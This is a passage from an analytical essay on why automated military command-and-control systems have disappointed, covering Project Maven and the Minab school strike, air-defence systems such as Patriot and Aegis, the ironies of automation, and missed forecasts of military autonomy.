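The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it carried out the attack is strong. According to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026), a preliminary military inquiry found that an American Tomahawk cruise missile had hit the school. No other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. According to Just Security, the inquiry's main finding was that out-of-date coding from the Defense Intelligence Agency had caused a targeting error. The site had become a school, but American databases still listed it as belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which had a compound next door.

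In September, investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. They ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the neighbouring compound, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The findings of the two inquiries are consistent, since the missile seems to have hit where it was aimed and the error lay in what people believed was there.

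It is much less clear whether Maven played a part. In March, Central Command declined to say whether AI had been involved. The military used Maven to help with the opening strikes, so the system may well have processed the school as a target. But there is no public evidence that computer vision or a language model picked out the building, and the database entry could have been wrong without any AI. O'Connor lists "an over-reliance on AI" among the reported causes but does not explain what the AI did.

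The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes reporting by Bloomberg, says officials maintain that people choose the targets and that Maven cannot correct the military's official databases. That defence is reasonable, but a platform that combines so many sources ought to be good at detecting when one source lists a base and another shows a school. Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the platform after Minab. It can now recheck old intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is civilian. The changes suggest that the version used in February did these things badly or not at all.

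People may also have had a chance to prevent the strike. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had flagged old intelligence that needed checking, and that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. It isn't clear whether that platform was Maven. Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) adds that senior commanders did not want to delay the target lists.

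If those sources are right, the commanders chose not to act on a warning, which is different from having only seconds to judge a machine's recommendation. Assuming each target took two hours, 25 analysts could have rechecked 1,000 old targets in two working weeks.

Other explanations have little to do with AI. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian casualties, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites current and former officials who said the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. American forces also made terrible mistakes long before Maven. In 1988 the crew of the warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

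Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI could speed up such errors if it copied what the military already did. He thought the greatest danger was that nobody would check the results afterwards. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm has shrunk from ten people to one. The new version of Maven may produce better warnings, but if CNN's sources are right, commanders already had warnings in February.

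## Why did these systems fall short where other automated defences worked?

Armed forces have relied on computers to shoot down missiles for more than forty years, often with good results. Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Iron Dome can each detect an incoming threat, calculate where it is going and aim at it with little human help. All four have to find and correctly identify targets, just as SAGE, Igloo White and Maven did, so their better records need explaining, as do their accidents.

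### Four defences with better records

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has put on its ships since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. One radar searches for anything approaching fast. Another follows both the target and the gun's bullets so a computer can correct the aim. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second covers its last five kilometres in about 17 seconds, so the crew usually decides beforehand whether to let the gun fire by itself. Other navies have similar guns, including the Russian AK-630M, listed in the *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021).

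The Phalanx gun has rarely been used against real missiles. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. In 1991 the Phalanx on another frigate, the *Jarrett*, fired at chaff released by the battleship *Missouri*, and some of the bullets hit the battleship. In January 2024 the destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, about a mile from the ship. These cases are too few to give a success rate, but they show that the gun can shoot down a missile when the crew has switched it on.

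Aegis is much larger. It connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and can track many aircraft at once. It has an automatic mode, though captains normally decide whether to fire. From late 2023, Aegis ships in the Red Sea shot down dozens of Houthi missiles and drones, and no Houthi missile is known to have hit an American warship over the following year. But in December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 fighter, whose crew ejected safely.

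Patriot is an Army system of radars, control stations and missile launchers that can move by road. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scud missiles of the 1991 Gulf War, did not break up in flight.

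Patriot's record in 1991 was much more doubtful. On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans after a Patriot battery failed to track it. GAO traced the failure to a software problem, according to The Register (2004). The computer counted time in tenths of a second, which a binary number can't represent exactly, so its clock drifted slightly with every count. After running continuously for about 100 hours, it was wrong by a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong part of the sky. The designers had expected crews to move the battery often, which would have restarted the clock.

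Israel has used Iron Dome against short-range rockets since 2011. Its radar detects a launch and a computer predicts where the rocket will land. If the rocket is heading for open ground, Iron Dome lets it fall. Israeli officials usually claim that the system intercepts about 90 per cent of the rockets it targets, though some outside analysts dispute this.

Enough rockets at once can still defeat Iron Dome. Hamas overwhelmed it in October 2023 with thousands of cheap rockets, according to The Conway Daily Sun. If a battery had 80 interceptors ready and each had a 90 per cent chance of success, it would stop about 45 of 50 rockets heading for a town. If 300 arrived together, it would stop about 72, or less than a quarter, however good its computer was.

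SAGE looks worse than other automated defences partly because even a small failure rate would have been a disaster. NORAD expected about 200 Soviet bombers in a first strike, so with a 90 per cent success rate, 20 would still have got through with nuclear weapons. A rocket that gets past Iron Dome may kill several people, but Israel can survive many such failures.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport to which Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters. The airliner was 27 minutes late and flying three or four miles off the centre of its usual corridor, though still inside it. It did not answer the ship's radio warnings. After learning of a possible threat, Captain William Rogers had less than five minutes to decide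 whether to fire. He fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, describes how the crew of the *Vincennes* came to believe that an F-14 was attacking. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with an identifying code. An operator on the ship picked up a military code, most likely from an F-14 on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. Aegis had also received the airliner's civilian code, but the crew knew that Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent both. A sailor looked for the flight in a printed schedule and missed it, partly because of a time-zone difference.

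The next mistake arose from a change in the airliner's track number. A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, was tracking the same aircraft under a different number, and the Aegis computer matched the two tracks and kept the frigate's number. It then gave the old number to an American jet that was descending towards an aircraft carrier. The airliner was climbing, but when Rogers asked about the old number, his crew correctly told him that the aircraft with that number was descending at 450 knots.

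In his review of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended both the captain and the equipment. He wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed", that its sensor data were accurate, and that nobody had advertised it as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. He doubted that the false report of a descent was decisive. Before the investigation was released, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the investigation blamed the operators.

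Crowe was right that the radar worked, but an accurate sensor is of limited use if people can't interpret its data in the time they have. He also recommended that the large display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which suggests that the design was part of the problem. The crew had to work this out from a series of altitude readings during a gun battle, while the ship was turning so sharply that loose objects flew across the room.

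The captain of the *Sides*, David Carlson, had less advanced equipment but correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He saw that it was climbing steadily, was giving off none of an F-14's electronic signals and did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it. But he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information and did not tell anyone.

Rogers had also taken his ship into Iranian waters against standing orders, according to Cox, and some other captains thought his aggressiveness had caused the crisis. A better display or a more cautious captain might have saved the airliner. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of people's role in air defence, also examines similar disasters in which other countries' missiles shot down airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

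### Patriot's friendly-fire losses

In 2003, Patriot stopped Iraqi missiles but also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains how this happened in *Patriot Wars*.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only after a person authorizes the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence that the Army briefly operated in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step.

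Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. After that loss, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that people could check each target before anything fired. Then radio interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The computer sent the missile towards the false track, where its seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

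Patriot had a very low error rate per sortie, shooting down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one in every 20,000. But only nine real missiles threatened the defended areas, so those two aircraft accounted for 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, only about one engagement in 450 would have hit a friendly aircraft. The automatic mode was much better suited to the heavy missile attack its designers had in mind than to the war that took place.

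Iraq's air force was grounded, so Patriot had no reason to fire at any aeroplane, as Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and critic of the system, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. But a rule against shooting at aeroplanes would not have saved the two friendly aeroplanes that Patriot shot down, because its computer had classified them as missiles.

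*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot misclassified aircraft. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and crew training did not cover it. Army culture instead encouraged crews to react quickly and to trust the system "without question". The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the military had never fixed its system of identification codes, which had performed badly in many exercises.

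### Testing six explanations

Six explanations recur in accounts of why automated command and control disappoints. A cause can explain why the larger programmes did worse than these defences only if it affected the programmes much more strongly.

| Explanation | SAGE, Igloo White, networked forces and Maven | Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Iron Dome | Does it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy adapts | Chaff, hidden roads, couriers and camouflage hid targets | Attackers can send decoys or large salvos, but must still approach | Yes, more than any other cause |
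| Errors multiply along the kill chain | Reports passed through many sites and people | One battery or ship does most steps and can often fire again | Partly |
| Data differ from training or design conditions | Maven failed in snow and jungle | Patriot failed at Dhahran and among friendly aircraft | Only partly, as both suffered |
| Officials measure activity instead of effect | Truck counts and targets struck hid weak results | Damage is usually visible, though Patriot's 1991 results are disputed | It explains why failures lasted |
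| Work moves to new human tasks | People interpreted signals, checked alarms and maintained data | Crews supervised machines and resolved unclear cases | No, but it helps explain the accidents |
| The threat or war changes | Missiles overtook SAGE, and insurgency followed the invasion of Iraq | Patriot's role changed from aircraft to missiles | Mainly for SAGE |

Enemy adaptation is the best-supported explanation because the same equipment gave different results against enemies with different options. Igloo White's sensors did well at Khe Sanh, where attackers had to approach one base, and poorly along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, where drivers could wait, hide or take another road. An anti-ship missile, like the attackers at Khe Sanh, has to come to the defender, even if its designers make it faster or harder to detect.

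Errors multiply in every defence, but a compact one has ways to make up for them. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting a missile and a battery fires two, the chance that both miss is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, provided they fail independently. The battery then stops the missile 91 per cent of the time. At Dhahran a second interceptor would not have helped, because the battery never tracked the Scud. SAGE had fewer ways to recover from an error, because a bomber that radar had not detected could escape the fighters however many there were.

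The Dhahran failure and Maven's early mistakes suggest that unfamiliar conditions affect old and new software alike. Patriot's engineers had written exact rules, and Maven's had trained a neural network on examples, but both systems failed when users used them in conditions the developers had not planned for. The automated defences did better overall because they faced a narrower range of conditions.

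Commanders who believed the truck counts had little reason to change their methods, so measuring activity made failures last longer, even though it did not cause any sensor to miss its target. A ship's crew, by contrast, learns within seconds whether a missile has hit the ship. The evidence was less clear for Patriot, whose performance in 1991 is disputed. Hawley writes that the Army came out of that war "very full of itself" about the system, and its confidence led to the misplaced trust of 2003.

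The comparison is biased because Phalanx and the other three are systems that armed forces kept. A sample of every automated defence ever proposed would look less successful. The Army closed Safeguard after a brief deployment under an arms treaty, and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1980s plan to shoot down nuclear missiles partly from space, never became a working system.

The Strategic Defense Initiative also points to a seventh explanation, the lack of realistic practice. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) revives the objections of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from one of the initiative's advisory panels in 1985. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions, and that military software becomes reliable only when people fix it in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and soldiers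 in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried computers. A nuclear missile attack would last 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for such repairs.

Parnas argued that software becomes reliable only after errors found in real use are corrected, and the other cases fit this well. Corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran the day after the Scud hit, and Maven's engineers retrained their models overnight in Ukraine. Iron Dome's developers have had years of rocket attacks to learn from. SAGE would have fought its only real battle without that experience, and its exercises were a poor substitute.

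### Good data and clear judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) offers a more general theory of where automation works. It treats modern AI as an inexpensive way to make statistical predictions, which it defines as filling in missing information, such as labelling a shape in a photograph as a truck or estimating where a missile will land. A decision also needs data to predict from, judgement about which outcomes matter, and action.

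Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make people more important in war, based on an argument from economics. When bread becomes cheaper, people buy more of it and therefore want more butter. Likewise, when prediction becomes easier, organizations make more predictions and need more data and judgement to use them. Businesses often have plenty of both, but in war the data tend to be unreliable and the aims disputed.

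An earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), sorts military tasks into four categories by the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgement. The table below adds examples from the systems above to these categories.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Automation works best: Phalanx firing at an approaching missile | Automation is risky: Patriot firing among friendly aircraft |
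| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: planners using Maven to choose targets | People do best: commanders deciding how to fight insurgents |

Patriot's place in the table explains the accidents of 2003. Everyone agreed that it should destroy enemy missiles and spare friendly aircraft, so engineers could write that rule into software in advance. But automating even a clear rule is dangerous when the data are bad. The software mistook a Tornado for a missile and treated it as one.

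Most of Igloo White's work belongs in the same category. Americans treated almost any truck on the trail as a target, so choosing targets took little judgement. The difficulty was finding and hitting the trucks. The theory also implies that connecting supply data to operational plans, which went well in the Pentagon's joint experiments, should be easier to automate than targeting. Lindsay recommends starting with personnel records, administration, logistics and repairs, according to the trade site OODA Loop.

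A practical weakness of the theory is that people have to know which category a task is in. In 2003 the Army believed that Patriot had good data until the accidents convinced it otherwise, although its own tests had suggested the problem years earlier. The enemy can also move a task from one category to another. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever opponent facing good predictions to "change the problem". Al Qaeda had already done so in Afghanistan by dressing fighters as herdsmen.

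AI has also moved beyond the labelling and forecasting that the theory mostly covers. Maven's language models suggest courses of action, which brings software closer to judgement. A model could learn to predict which option a commander would choose, and might do so very accurately in familiar cases. But somebody still has to decide whether the commander's past choices were good, and whether they apply to a war with different aims.

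People can become more important even if armies need fewer of them. If 20 people using Maven can do targeting work that once took 2,000, each of the 20 may have much more influence over who lives and dies.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about factories and power plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the human share of the work can become harder as machines improve. She wrote that designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate, which are usually the hardest.

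Automation also makes operators less able to take over when it fails. Manual skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may be clumsy when it fails. Operators who control a plant by hand build up a detailed sense of what it is doing, and some arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to do this. Someone who takes over suddenly from a computer has no such preparation.

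Watching the machine is difficult too. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a screen where little happens. An alarm can help, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Her most serious objection is that designers install a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, then ask a person to check those decisions. If the computer works faster and uses more information, the person monitoring it can't follow its reasoning in time and so has "an impossible task".

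Patriot followed this pattern closely. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the human-factors study of the 2003 losses, described the crews' work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills operators needed to track aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with someone at the controls.

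The same thing could have happened in SAGE. In the Sky Shield exercises, chaff forced its operators to go back to tracking by hand, and many still remembered how. After ten years of automatic tracking, fewer would have remembered, and the enemy would have chosen when they had to do it.

Bainbridge's argument fits Maven less neatly, because an analyst checking hundreds of boxes or a commander approving hundreds of strikes is not bored and gets plenty of practice. The danger is that they have too little time for each decision. Both problems can leave a person approving whatever the machine proposes, but a Patriot crew needs realistic practice, whereas a Maven cell needs fewer targets or more people.

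The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control. More control would help if they had the time and skill to use it, but Hawley doubts that anyone can reliably supervise such a complex machine. After the second loss, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive before units can get permission, so the order prevented further accidents by effectively taking Patriot out of the war, though luckily there were no more missiles for it to stop.

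Better training is a more promising answer. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. Hawley points to aircraft-carrier decks and nuclear submarines, where crews do dangerous, complicated work with few accidents because they expect things to go wrong. The Army added friendly-fire scenarios to Patriot training after 2003, but did not lengthen it much, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became experts. Similar mistakes continued in operational tests.

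Operators can't use a simulator to learn about faults that nobody has imagined, but they can learn how to investigate something strange. Bainbridge noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Thirty years later, the review *The Ironies of Automation Still Going Strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable, "but the ironies are still there".

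### Did strategy fail instead?

Defenders of these programmes have a good alternative explanation. They say the technology was reasonable, but political leaders gave it impossible jobs, such as making Iraqis accept an occupation or making Iran's government give in.

One way to test this is to imagine that each system had worked perfectly. A perfect SAGE would have stopped every bomber but no missiles, leaving the country open to attack. A perfect Maven would have avoided the school at Minab if it had corrected the out-of-date record, but Iran might well have kept fighting. Perfect knowledge of enemy positions would have saved American lives at Anaconda and warned the battalion at Objective Peach, but it would not have solved the problems of governing Afghanistan or Iraq.

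In Igloo White's case, by contrast, the technology's failure did affect the campaign, so strategy only partly explains the outcome. If the system had found every truck and guided a bomb onto it, North Vietnam could hardly have moved tanks and artillery through Laos for its 1972 invasion. The North might have found another route, but the war in the South would have been very different for a while.

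Strategy also can't explain failures in the military task itself. SAGE lost track of bombers even in exercises, when there was no war to win. The hidden positions at Anaconda would have been just as hard to detect if the war in Afghanistan had had a different purpose. Weak technology and enemy countermeasures therefore explain much of the disappointment on the battlefield, while strategy explains more of how the campaigns turned out.

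The automated defences that worked have an advantage in this comparison because nobody expects them to win wars. Iron Dome has saved many Israelis but has not ended the rocket attacks. Patriot stopped the missiles it faced in 2003, but the occupation of Iraq still went badly. Both would also have fallen short if their sponsors had promised victory.

Politics can also determine which technology a government buys and how honestly officials judge it. McNamara wanted the barrier in Laos partly because it might let him stop bombing North Vietnam. Lindsay argues that military services and contractors gain much from overselling AI, while the people who would benefit from scepticism are scattered and have less reason to organize. Parnas was troubled by people who knew that the missile-defence software could not be built but wanted the project to continue because it might fund good research. Leaders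 with unrealistic aims and developers whose products can't meet them can encourage each other for years.

### What more capable AI could change

More capable AI could prevent many of the clerical mistakes in these accidents. On the *Vincennes*, software could have matched the late flight with the schedule in the right time zone, detected that the track number now belonged to a different aircraft, and shown Rogers that the airliner was climbing. In Iraq, it could have warned the battalion officer that "ready" would make a launcher fire. These checks don't require a machine that decides whom to kill, and ordinary software could have done some of them at the time.

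AI should also cope better with unfamiliar conditions. Engineers can train models on more varied examples, and can train them to flag images unlike any in their training data. AI can also translate between databases, which would reduce the information lost as reports pass from one unit to another. It can monitor a screen all night without becoming less attentive, which removes one of the problems Bainbridge described.

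A second AI that checks the first would help most if the two made different mistakes. If each check misses 10 per cent of errors independently, only 1 per cent get past both. If both rely on the same faulty radar track or the same old target list, they may miss exactly the same errors, in which case the second check would add nothing. The interference that created Patriot's false missile would have misled any program that received only that radar's data.

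Some of the missing information is harder to get. AI may find a camouflaged tank from faint clues that people overlook, and it can suggest where to send a drone for another look. But it can't identify the people in a van from a video that shows only the roof, and it can't recover a message sent by motorcycle courier unless another sensor or a person has picked up some trace of it. More sensors would help, but the enemy would then look for ways to evade them.

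Enemies will therefore keep finding countermeasures to each improvement, though AI could make those countermeasures more expensive or shorten the time they work. North Vietnamese drivers could rely on the same gap in the Air Force's timetable for months. Software that detected their use of the gap within a day would have forced them to keep finding new ones. This could be a large advantage in a long war, unless the enemy had similar software.

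However good its computer is, a battery can run out of interceptors, so a large enough salvo will still get through. AI might help to design cheaper interceptors or to choose which rockets matter most, but an attacker can also use it to build cheaper rockets. The outcome will depend partly on whether the defender can manufacture more interceptors than the attacker can manufacture rockets.

Better AI also can't settle what a war is for or how many civilian deaths are acceptable. It could estimate the likely deaths from a strike more accurately than a tired officer, and accurately report the uncertainty. But a commander who wants a high target count can ignore the estimate, as officials reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence before Minab.

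Bainbridge's central problem could get worse as AI improves. If software handles 99 cases in 100 correctly, the person overseeing it has to recognize the one that needs help among 99 that don't. If it handles 9,999 in 10,000 correctly, that person will have seen almost no failures before having to deal with one. Removing the person would end the need to keep someone alert, but it would also remove the last chance to catch a mistake like the one that killed the pilot of the F/A-18.

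## What does this record say about forecasts of military AI autonomy?

Armed forces have to plan for equipment ten or twenty years ahead, so officers and legislators often predict what machines will do and by when. Several of their deadlines have now passed, and most of the predictions were too optimistic. But forecasts of progress in AI itself have recently been too pessimistic.

### The automated battlefield of 1979

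In an October 1969 speech, printed as *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, General Westmoreland predicted that "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield". He was then the Army's chief of staff and had commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968.

He was trying to solve a real problem in Vietnam, where American troops had plenty of helicopters and firepower but often could not find the enemy. The Army was using more and more of its infantry just to search. New sensors had improved the search, and hundreds of surveillance, night-vision and information-processing devices already existed or were in development. He thought the Army's next job was to combine them into one system.

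He expected that sensors would watch combat areas 24 hours a day and that commanders would always know what was happening, down to individual squads and platoons. Computers and data links would locate, track and target the enemy almost instantly, and weapons would nearly always hit with the first shot. The Army would then need fewer troops to pin an enemy in place.

Westmoreland wanted a system that would help commanders decide, and he did not predict a computer that chose whom to attack. He thought the Army would still need mobile troops and skilled individuals. He also acknowledged that infantry was still bearing the brunt of the fighting in Vietnam, and that some people would call his expectations unrealistic.

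His best argument came from history. The tanks of the First World War were slow, clumsy and largely ineffective, and only a few people saw what they would become. He was right that the first version of a weapon is a poor guide to later ones, but his examples gave only weak support for his ten-year forecast. Helicopters did go from 1950s transports to an airmobile division in about a decade, but tanks took more than twenty years to get from the battle of Cambrai in 1917 to the German victories of 1940. Both were also single machines, whereas he was predicting a system that would combine hundreds of devices to find a hidden enemy.

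The Army had nothing like this by October 1979. In 2003, 24 years after the deadline, three Iraqi brigades surprised an American battalion at Objective Peach. Westmoreland was right about the general direction, and parts of his forecast did come true, decades late. Drones can now watch an area around the clock, and the first day of the Iran war in 2026 came closer to his description than anything the Army did in the 1970s.

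### Later deadlines

In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that within the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on Earth. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) reported that the prediction had in a sense already come true, because American sensors could find anything significant in an area if they were all concentrated there. One official expected the Air Force to reach the full goal around 2010.

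Operation Anaconda tested the more modest claim less than two years later, when all the available sensors together missed more than half of the enemy positions in one valley. Fogleman was only partly right. By his own deadline, the end of 2025, American forces could follow many vehicles in the open, but cover and camouflage still hid others.

In *Public Law 106-398*, the U.S. Congress set a goal in 2000 that a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind enemy lines, would be unmanned by 2010, and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. A goal is not quite a forecast, since legislators may aim high to push the armed forces along. But these goals were easier than they sound, because remotely controlled machines counted and the military could have met both goals without any autonomy.

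Neither goal was met. *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007) recounts that the Pentagon ended its joint programme to develop an unmanned combat aircraft well before the 2010 deadline. The ground goal covered only vehicles bought through Future Combat Systems, and after the Pentagon cancelled those vehicles, almost none were left to count towards it. The National Academies had warned in 2002 that robot technology might not develop fast enough for the Army's schedule. Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, later called the goal "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*. The Army did find ground robots useful for narrower jobs, such as dealing with roadside bombs.

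Ten years after the deadline, the Army was still developing a robotic combat vehicle to scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks. Soldiers riding nearby would control it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) reports that the Army hoped AI might eventually let one operator control several vehicles. Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University, told FedScoop in 2020 that such vehicles shift work more than they remove it. Someone further down the chain of command has to supervise each truck instead of the commander.

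The Pentagon launched Replicator in August 2023 with a much shorter deadline, aiming to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous drones and other uncrewed machines within two years. *DOD Replicator Initiative* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cites a former defence official who said that only hundreds had arrived by that deadline. T. S. Allen, who had directed the effort until earlier in the summer of 2025, also spoke of hundreds delivered, with "thousands more on contract", according to DefenseScoop (2025). *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that he thought the goal was on track when he left. That may be a fair description of the contracts, but the drones still on order were not yet available to soldiers.

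### A third of the military

The deadlines for General Mark Milley's forecasts have not passed yet. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a post he left in 2023, he predicted that much of the world's armies, navies and air forces would be robotic within 15 years, perhaps sooner, according to the South China Morning Post's *Top US general predicts much of world's armies, navies and air forces*. In July 2024, he guessed that "a third, maybe 25% to a third" of the US military would be robotic in ten to 15 years, according to Army Times (2024). He added that AI systems could command these robots. Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* (2024) reports that he expected other countries to design their forces similarly.

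The upper end of Milley's guess, a third within 15 years, matches the goal Congress set for ground vehicles in 2000. His guess will also be hard to check, because he did not say what he was counting. Suppose a brigade of 4,000 soldiers buys 2,000 small drones. Robots now make up a third of its 6,000 soldiers and machines, but it still has 4,000 soldiers and may need more to fly the drones. If he meant that robots would take over a third of soldiers' jobs, they would have to replace about 1,300 of the 4,000. An army could meet the first definition next year and still not meet the second for decades.

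Chinese forecasts are often vaguer still. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and its armed forces aim to complete their modernization by 2035, but neither statement specifies how much machines will do by themselves. Some Chinese military writers go further and predict a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human minds and commanders leave most decisions to machines, but they give no date against which to check the prediction.

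| Forecast or goal | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westmoreland: an automated battlefield | 1969 | 1979 | Missed by decades |
| Fogleman: the ability to find, track and target anything that moves | 1996 | 2025 | Partly met, but not against hidden targets |
| Congress: a third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | 2000 | 2010 | Missed |
| Congress: a third of new ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2000 | 2015 | Missed |
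| Pentagon: thousands of Replicator drones in the field | 2023 | August 2025 | Missed, with hundreds delivered |
| Milley: much of the world's forces robotic | By 2023 | By 2038 | Not yet due |
| Milley: 25 to 33 per cent of the US military robotic | 2024 | 2034–39 | Not yet due |

### How much the past cases can prove

Reference-class forecasting means predicting how a new case will turn out from the outcomes of similar past cases. A family that expects its new kitchen to take six weeks would first ask how long other families' kitchens took. If most took ten weeks, the family would start from ten and then consider what is different about its own. The method helps because people planning a project tend to think about its details and forget the delays that similar projects ran into.

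Of the table's five forecasts and goals for military automation whose deadlines have passed, four were missed and one was partly met. This is limited evidence, because five is a very small number, all five are American, and the table leaves out some successes. The scientists who proposed Igloo White were about right that a first version would take a year or so, and Project Maven put its first software in the field by the end of 2017, as promised.

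The record looks worse than it is because failures get more attention than successes. If half of 20 programmes failed, but historians and journalists wrote about eight of the failures and only two of the successes, their readers would conclude that 80 per cent of programmes fail. SAGE, Igloo White and Future Combat Systems are well known partly because they disappointed people. Few critics write about the Phalanx gun, and including it would make the record look better.

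The old technology was also much less general than today's AI. Igloo White's computers could do little more than match sensor signals to a map, whereas a current AI model can read a report, interpret a photograph and write software. Programmes that failed because their computers were too weak are therefore poor evidence about AI in 2036, but enemies will still hide, so programmes that failed because the enemy hid are better evidence.

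Forecasts look much more accurate in a different reference class, ground warfare technology in general. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about such technology in 2020. The five sources ranged from a think tank's report to a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, and the average was 0.76. The average was 0.95 for forecasts about sensors, 0.81 for command and control, and 0.50 for weapons fired at visible targets.

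These scores are so much better mainly because Kott and Perconti used an easier test. They counted a technology as having arrived if any country had built and tested a working system, offered one for sale or used one, even experimentally. They deliberately ignored how many systems an army had bought, because that depends on politics and need as well as technology. They also did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict.

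One of the 81 forecasts was that an army would use a robotic ground vehicle as a scout. Seven of nine scientists judged it entirely true by 2018, two years before the forecast date. The technology existed, but in 2025 the US Army, which had wanted a robotic scout since 2000, was still developing its own and had not put one into general use.

### Forecasts of AI that were too low

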